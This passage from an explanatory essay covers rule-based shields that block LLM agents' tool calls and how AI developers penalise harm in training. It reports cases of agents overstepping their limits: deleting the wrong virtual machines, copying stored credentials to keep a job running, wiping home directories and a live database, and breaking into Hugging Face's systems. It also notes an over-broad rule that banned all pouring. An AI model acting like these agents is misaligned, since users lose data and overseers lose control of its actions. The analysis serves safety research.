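The researchers wrote these rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks, so the results mainly show that AgentSpec can catch known problems. They then had OpenAI's o1 write rules after seeing 10% of the cases. These rules caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases, but some covered only the sensitive files named in the examples. One rule for the household robot banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

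### Temporal rules during generation

Many company policies concern the order of actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C to enforce such rules. One rule requires a customer-service agent to identify the customer before it opens an order, and to confirm that the order belongs to that customer.

As the model writes a tool call, Agent-C translates the rules, the earlier calls and the proposed call into a logical formula. A solver checks whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model try again. With open-weight models, Agent-C can regenerate only part of the text, but with commercial models it has to resend the whole prompt.

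This test is weaker than Alshiekh and colleagues' game, which requires safety against every possible response. Opening the tank's valve at 4 litres would pass the solver's test, because the level might rise slowly. The difference disappears for rules that only require something to happen before a call, because nothing that happens later can change whether the call complies.

The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customers of an online shop and an airline. The table compares Agent-C with AgentSpec and DynaGuard, which uses a second language model as a judge. A task counts as successful only if the agent also followed the policy.

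| Model and guardrail | Shop: policy followed | Shop: task success | Airline: policy followed | Airline: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
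| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

The 100% figures largely follow from the design, because Agent-C never runs a call that breaks one of its encoded rules. They don't show that those rules capture everything the written policy is meant to cover. The gains in task success are more informative. An agent that breaks the policy always fails on this measure, so a guardrail that steers it back to a permitted route can raise its score. DynaGuard shows that blocking alone can lower the score.

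In 17 further shop tasks, the customer asked for something the policy forbids. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of runs, and with Agent-C it never did. Agent-C's checks were slower than AgentSpec's. For Qwen3-32B, the average time per ordinary task rose from 333 to 480 seconds.

### Predicting violations

A rule that takes effect just before a violation may leave the agent with no good options. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A useful warning would come while the robot still has time to return.

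ProbGuard describes each situation by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. From recorded runs, it estimates how often the agent moves from one combination of answers to another. It then calculates how likely the agent is to stay safe given its current situation, and intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold. Unlike a probabilistic shield, which assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on, ProbGuard assumes that it will act as it usually does.

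The table shows results for a simulated household agent based on GPT-4o-mini. ProbGuard either stopped the agent, or warned it and let it plan again.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn and replan | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs but also most useful work. Warning the agent instead preserved more of that work, but the agent could ignore the warning.

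The researchers also applied ProbGuard to Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard gave up to 15.8 seconds of warning and raised no false alarms in safe test scenarios. A threshold of 0.7 extended the longest warning to 38.7 seconds but caused a false alarm in every safe scenario. With the probabilities calculated in advance, each check took about 100 milliseconds for driving and less than 50 for the household agent.

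The estimates rest on only 30 recorded runs per task or scenario. For the household agent, the formal accuracy guarantee would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs. An event that never occurred in 30 independent runs could still have a probability of nearly 10%, so this method, like tail objectives, has difficulty with rare harms.

### A shield built from a company manual

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these systems to Alshiekh and colleagues' construction. It starts from a manual written for employees, such as a company's rules for booking travel. Language models translate the manual into temporal logic and separate constraints on arguments, and revise the translation until it agrees with a set of test cases. An algorithm then turns the temporal rules into a game between the agent and its environment.

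At each point in the game, MENTOR marks which calls are unsafe and which make progress towards completing the task. In the travel example, the agent must check the distance before it books anything, and it may not book a flight for a trip under 500 km. If it tries to book a train too early, MENTOR blocks the call, cites the rule and suggests the distance check. MENTOR also stops the agent from finishing while a required booking is missing, unless the agent has reached a limit on the number of calls.

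MENTOR can work in either of the two ways that Alshiekh and colleagues described. Its prompt shield checks each complete tool call and rejects it if it is unsafe. Its token shield acts while the model is writing. It assigns zero probability to text that would lead only to unsafe tools and raises the probability of text that leads to useful ones. The token shield still needs a final check, because individually acceptable arguments can form a forbidden combination.

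The next table shows results for two commercial models on MANTRA, a benchmark from largely the same research group. Each figure is the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all five attempts. The standard errors are about five to eight percentage points.

| Task area | GPT-5.4 mini: no shield | GPT-5.4 mini: MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5: no shield | Claude Haiku 4.5: MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
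| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

On banking tasks from another benchmark, the prompt shield raised Llama 3.1's score from 0% to 76%. Anand and colleagues report negligible delay. A second language model turns the user's request and written tool results into facts that the shield can check, at a cost of at most 1.2 US cents per task.

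Even so, a shielded agent failed at least once in five attempts on 23% to 74% of the tasks in the table. The game guarantees safety only for the translated rules and the facts it receives. If the translation omits a rule or the second model misreads a distance, MENTOR can permit a forbidden call.

### Which rules a shield can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studied gates, which are components that allow or block each action before it takes effect. Ray proved that a gate that always receives correct facts and never interferes with compliant behaviour can enforce only safety properties, meaning rules whose every violation becomes certain at some definite moment. The gate must also be able to compute whether that moment has come.

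A daily limit on payments to each recipient meets these conditions, because the gate can add up the payments and block any that would exceed the limit. A rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation does not meet them, because the gate cannot reverse a completed payment or force the agent to confirm it, and blocking the payment would interfere with an agent that would have confirmed. Agent-C and MENTOR partly avoid this problem by treating the end of a session as an action they can block. But neither can make the agent perform the missing step, so Agent-C can end a session with an error and MENTOR can reach its call limit.

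A developer with a large set of rules may want to know whether a particular rule can ever take effect. Ray proved that no algorithm can answer this for every set of rules if the rule language includes two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. An algorithm can always answer it for a restricted language in which counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. The restricted language can still express spending limits and rules such as "send nothing after the user withdraws permission".

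Other rules depend on judgement. Enforcing "never email personal information to an unapproved recipient" requires recognising personal information, and a language model that does so will make mistakes. A stricter threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless actions. Ray showed that, for a fixed set of cases, no rule for combining or adjusting the same scores can avoid this trade-off.

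Ray tested 23 models as judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were violations. With a permitted miss rate of 10%, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. With a permitted miss rate of 5%, every judge blocked everything. The small sample can explain this, because the statistical method needs at least 1/δ − 1 examples of violations to guarantee a miss rate of at most δ. A 5% rate requires 19 examples, and each half of the data contained only 17 or 18. Guaranteeing at most one miss per 1,000 violations would require at least 999 examples, which would be hard to collect for very rare harms.

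Blocking also changes what an agent does next. Two agents can behave identically without a gate, but when blocked, one may stop while the other tries a different violation. Logs of unblocked behaviour therefore cannot show how well a gate will work. In one of Ray's experiments, an agent completed 389 tasks both with and without a gate that blocked relatively few calls. It carried out a harmful instruction only without the gate in 29 tasks, and only with the gate in 22 others.

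### Free text and code

A water tank has a level and a valve setting, so the designer can list every change that matters. The same is roughly true of an agent with a few narrow tools. For example, a refund has an amount, an order and a recipient, and a database can confirm all three. In such settings, a shield can completely rule out a stated violation, even one the agent would rarely attempt. Expected-cost limits and tail objectives offer no comparable guarantee.

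The analogy weakens when the argument of a tool call is a program. A script's effect depends on the files, permissions and other programs present when it runs, and no general procedure can determine in advance what an arbitrary program will do. AgentSpec's checks for the coding agent search the source code for particular features, such as a request to an untrusted website. Wang and colleagues regard this as an initial safeguard and suggest that tracking data through the program would make it more accurate. A sandbox can contain some of the damage from scripts that such checks miss.

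The text an agent writes for people can also cause harm. MENTOR checks tool calls but cannot ensure that the agent's written answers are correct, so it would let through a false medical claim in an ordinary reply.

A robot's shield can also fail when something happens that its model omits, as the burst pipe showed. But an engineer can measure a tank's maximum inflow and add a margin, whereas nobody has a comparable bound on the possible effects of a shell command.

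### In training or only in deployment

Alshiekh and colleagues' shields and Oh and colleagues' filters operate while the agent learns and can stay on afterwards. AgentSpec, Agent-C, ProbGuard and MENTOR operate only after the model has been trained, and do not change it. They therefore shield language-model agents but are not part of the reinforcement learning that trains those agents.

An agent that has never trained with a shield may not know how to respond to one. Anand and colleagues observed that agents under other guardrails often repeated the same blocked call. Control engineers had seen a similar problem in robots whose policies did not account for the filter. MENTOR's suggestions help with this during a task, whereas training behind the shield would let the agent learn which calls work.

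Training behind a shield could also remove some accidental rewards. In the earlier example of the agent that deleted backups, a shield that blocked the deletion would remove the advantage that led training to reinforce deleting them. The agent might still propose deletions, so either the shield would have to stay on after training or the reward would have to penalise the proposals.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) compiles temporal rules into automata that can either block an agent's calls or grade its recorded runs. The paper uses the grades for evaluation, but a developer could also treat each violation as a cost in a constrained Markov decision process.

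## What AI companies disclose about rare costs in their training

A developer could count each violation of a temporal rule as a cost in training, but outsiders learn whether a company trains its released models that way only from what it publishes. The published accounts bring harm into training in several ways, which these labels help to sort:

- **Mixed reward:** the developer combines a score for harm with other scores in a fixed way.
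- **Threshold rule:** the reward, or the developer's reaction, changes when a score crosses a set line.
- **Severity penalty:** worse harm loses more reward.
- **Constraint:** training holds expected cost to a numerical limit, usually with a Lagrange multiplier.
- **Tail measure:** training optimises the worst fraction of outcomes, as with CVaR.

A method can fit more than one label.

### Llama 2 and rule-based rewards

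Meta's report on Llama 2 (2023), an open-weight chat model, describes a threshold rule for choosing between two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, which both gave scores between 0 and 1. Training used only the safety score if the prompt carried a safety tag or the response's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used only the helpfulness score. On an untagged prompt, a response with a helpfulness score of 0.9 therefore received a reward of 0.9 if its safety score was 0.16, but 0.14 if its safety score was 0.14.

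Meta then converted the chosen score z to log(z/(1 − z)), which turns 0.14 into −1.8 and 0.001 into −6.9, and rescaled the results. This reward had no lower bound before the rescaling. But the safety score, like other learned preference scores, did not measure the amount of damage.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) are a mixed reward. A language model checks each response against short statements, such as whether a refusal lectures the user, and a weighted sum of the results is added to the ordinary helpfulness score. OpenAI fitted the weights so that better responses would outscore worse ones by a margin. Once that margin is met, the fitting does nothing more to separate a bad response from a disastrous one. The method has neither a cost limit nor a multiplier, although Joshua Achiam, who had worked on constrained policy optimisation and Safety Gym, was a co-author. OpenAI's *From hard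 refusals to safe-completions* describes rule-based rewards as the company's way of trading off helpfulness and safety for GPT-4, and safe-completions as the next step, for GPT-5.

### Safe-completions in GPT-5

Earlier OpenAI models learned to judge from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this can fail. OpenAI's o3 model gave full calculations for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the request read like a technical exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same figures. Safe-completion training evaluates the response instead of the user's apparent intent.

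In the first of two training stages, a reasoning model receives safety-related prompts with the relevant policy attached. It can answer fully, give only general guidance, or decline and suggest alternatives. A judge model removes unsafe answers, and the new model learns to imitate the rest without seeing the policy.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. One reward model gives each response a safety score s, and another gives it a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

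r = h · s.

A response that fully complies with the policy has s = 1, a borderline and mild violation has a value in between, and a severe or definite violation has s = 0. A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal well and offering something useful instead. The following scores are invented, but follow these rules:

| Response | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
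|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer to a harmless question | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| General guidance on a sensitive question | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Detailed answer that slightly oversteps the policy | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Definite violation with limited potential for harm | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usable instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

This is a mixed reward with a severity penalty. Yuan and colleagues say the aim is to maximise helpfulness within the constraints of the safety policy, and they cite Safe RLHF's Lagrangian method as earlier work. But their formula has no limit on expected cost and no multiplier, so they borrow only the word "constraint", which is the first grade of carry-over.

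### The floor at zero

The severity penalty distinguishes between mild violations but not between definite ones. A catastrophic answer can lose no more reward than the worst ordinary one, because neither can score below zero. A tail measure would need fine distinctions among the worst outcomes.

The floor also limits how much a rare catastrophe can matter on average. If a model gives a catastrophic answer once in a thousand responses, its average reward falls by at most 0.001. More generally, suppose that a cautious style of answering has a helpfulness of 0.80 and is always safe, while a bolder style has a helpfulness of 0.81 but commits a definite violation with probability p. The bolder style earns more on average if

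0.81 × (1 − p) > 0.80,

which holds for any p below about 1.2%. How much damage the violations do has no effect on this calculation. If the worst violations scored −1,000 instead of 0, a failure once in a thousand responses could cost about a full point, and the cautious style would be the better choice.

Bounding a learned score helps avoid the very large updates that extreme values can produce. An upper bound also rules out the catastrophic Goodhart result, in which rare scoring errors make the average reward arbitrarily high, but a lower bound isn't needed for this. A developer could keep the upper bound at 1 and let the worst answers score far below zero, at the risk of less stable training. GRPO's usual normalisation would, however, remove most of the extra severity.

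### Milder failures in testing

In OpenAI's tests, safe-completion training reduced the severity of failures. Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. One pair resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, data and general ability. Each model answered each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users four times, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

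In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers safer on dual-use prompts, which ask for information that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Safety on malicious prompts was about the same overall, with a small decline for illegal activities. Safe answers to malicious prompts scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, because the model explained risks or offered alternatives instead of just refusing. GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

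A separate test used 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, including some that only looked dangerous. Among the answers judged unsafe, 42.7% of o3's had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. Answers with high potential for harm made up 3.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion version was as safe as the refusal version and about half a point more helpful.

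People who had not seen OpenAI's policy then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal version's. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal version more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, against 85% of o3's. The share of answers with the lowest safety rating was a third smaller for the safe-completion version than for the refusal version, and half as large for GPT-5 Thinking as for o3.

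The reward's floor therefore did not prevent failures from becoming milder. They probably became milder because the models learned to leave out operational details, which made unsafe answers less useful to an attacker. However, the controlled comparison does not isolate the effect of the severity penalty, because the two versions also learned from different example answers. The tests are also too small to measure very rare failures. Even if none of a model's 36,000 answers to the main set of prompts had been catastrophic, the true rate could still have been about one in 12,000.

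### Training Codex to leave the user's work alone

A coding agent can destroy data with one command. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits by the user during a task. When training GPT-5.3-Codex with reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore used a second model to simulate a user who made edits that conflicted with the agent's work. The agent earned a reward if it did not revert those edits.

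OpenAI appears to combine the reward for restraint with the reward for completing the task, but it does not explain how, or whether the model loses more reward for deleting a week's work than for undoing one line.

The simulated user also makes a rare danger common in training. If real users made conflicting edits in 1% of sessions and the agent reverted 24% of those edits, a batch of 512 ordinary sessions would contain about one reverted edit. With a simulated user who makes a conflicting edit in every session, the batch would contain about 123. CeSoR also oversampled dangerous conditions but corrected for this with importance weights, whereas OpenAI mentions no correction and no risk level.

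OpenAI built a new test of whether agents preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions. The company's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports results for three models, along with a harder test in which the agent had to undo its own changes after a long task while leaving the user's work intact. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.4 Thinking specifically for this, again with simulated user work.

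| Model | Destructive actions avoided | Long tasks: user's work preserved | Long tasks: own changes perfectly reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

GPT-5.3-Codex cut the failure rate on the first test from 24% to 12%, but did worse than its predecessor on the second. Learning not to revert a user's edits evidently did not teach it to distinguish its own work from the user's during cleanup. GPT-5.4 Thinking improved greatly with specific training, but still failed to preserve the user's work in almost half of these difficult cases.

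The gain on the first test may not come from reinforcement learning alone, because OpenAI also added instructions to the Codex command-line program that tell the agent to ask the user about conflicting edits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the company had tested and deployed earlier models with extra cautionary prompts. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data even without those prompts, partly so that the model could work more independently. The largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.83 on avoidance, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. When the agent also had to complete the task correctly, OpenAI reports 0.44 for both models. The smallest version, Luna, scored 0.73 on avoidance and 0.32 on the combined measure.

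### Actions beyond the user's intent

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI also simulated how the model would behave in the company's own coding work. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued partly completed sessions from earlier models, and a monitor graded the results for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Another model imitated the responses of the agent's tools. When a judge had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, so the simulation was fairly convincing.

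Severity level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling monitoring. GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. OpenAI had not seen GPT-5.6 Sol reach level 4, which requires evidence of a broader misaligned plan.

In one real case, a user authorised an agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped their active processes and deleted working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. In another case, the agent searched for stored login credentials and copied them to a different machine to keep a job running. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to excessive eagerness and a tendency to treat anything not explicitly forbidden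 as allowed, and suspects that greater persistence at high reasoning effort contributes.

The severity scale resembles a cost signal because it is separate from task success and gives higher values to worse conduct, but the card describes it as a monitoring tool, not as part of the reward. The scale is coarse near the top, where level 3 could cover both uploading one private image to an unapproved service and erasing a company's cloud storage.

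OpenAI uses a similar simulation to forecast disallowed content in ChatGPT. It predicted that about 8.6 in 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's turns would violate the harassment policy, and that the rate of disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. These forecasts estimate the rates of far rarer events than most safety benchmarks cover, but they don't account for how severe each violation is.

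### The file deletions of July 2026

Within a week of the GPT-5.6 system card's publication on July 9, users reported serious data losses. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes three cases. Joey Kudish said that the agent finished its task, then began a cleanup nobody had requested and deleted personal files in his home directory. He was able to recover using backups. Bruno Lemos reported that the agent had emptied the tables of a live database by running destructive tests on it. Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac after giving the agent full access to the computer.

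In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, said that the company had investigated a handful of reports. He said the deletions most commonly happened when users had given the agent full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review of risky actions. The agent tried to change $HOME, a setting that normally points to the home directory, to point to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This explanation fits the lost personal files better than the emptied database.

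Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes Sottiaux announcing a revised developer message (the model's standing instructions), more guidance towards safer permission modes, and additional safeguards in the software around the model. None of these remedies changes the training objective. Sottiaux also called the incidents extremely rare and promised to explain the cause in detail. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, a brief secondary account, lists two further remedies, reinforcement-learning safety training and stronger automatic checks on dangerous deletions, but does not describe the reward.

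A shield suits this failure well because "Do not delete the home directory" is a simple rule, and a program can check a deletion's target before the command runs, at least when the target is clear. Training alone is less dependable because the mistake may rarely appear in a batch and may go unpenalised in a sandbox. But a shield protects only users who leave it on, and the typical victims were working without one.

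### Graders and thresholds after the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI announced broader changes to training after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that same month. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it is integrating "alignment reward models" across reinforcement learning for its most capable models. These graders are meant to identify and discourage unsafe behaviour in every task and at every stage of training. OpenAI says it is also adding training data on actions that could harm outside parties. From the description, this appears to be another mixed reward, but OpenAI does not give a formula, a weight for harm or a range of scores.

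The same report announces thresholds for intervening in a training run. Depending on how severe the misaligned behaviour is, staff may contain it immediately, correct it during the run or correct it before the next one. These thresholds are closer to a constraint than the rewards described so far, because they require a response when measured harm exceeds a set level. Unlike with a Lagrange multiplier, people decide what to change. OpenAI has not published the thresholds.

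In a later account of GPT-6 Astra's development, OpenAI says it used a two-week pause in some frontier training partly to strengthen alignment training and thresholds. In tests of browsing and office work, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions or data loss. This result is encouraging, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the new graders.

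### What silence can show

None of the training methods described above uses a published limit on expected cost, a Lagrange multiplier or CVaR. Almost all of these cases come from OpenAI, so they don't show what Anthropic, Google or the main Chinese developers do. Yuan and colleagues mention one Anthropic example. The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes a preference for responses that both comply with policy and help the user more, which balances the two aims implicitly.

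The more likely a company is to disclose a method it uses, the more strongly an omission suggests that it doesn't use that method. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a company uses a Lagrange multiplier. If a company using one would mention it 90% of the time, the omission lowers the estimate to about 2%, but if it would mention it only 30% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 15%.

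System cards are closer to the second case because they mainly report evaluations and safeguards. The general section on data and training in the GPT-5.6 card is three short paragraphs, nearly identical to those in the GPT-5.4 card. It says that the models learn to reason through reinforcement learning but gives no reward formula, so the lack of any mention of a multiplier is weak evidence that training didn't use one.

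The safe-completions paper is more informative because it states the formula, which is direct evidence that this part of GPT-5's safety training used a product of two scores. Other parts may have used something else. Reports on open-weight models can also be detailed, as Meta's was for Llama 2, but the weights themselves do not record the training objective.

Testing a finished model would not answer the question either, because one developer could use a multiplier and another a fixed penalty, and their models could still behave identically. In the example of policies A and B, a multiplier that has settled at 188.8 gives the agent the same reward as a fixed penalty of 188.8.
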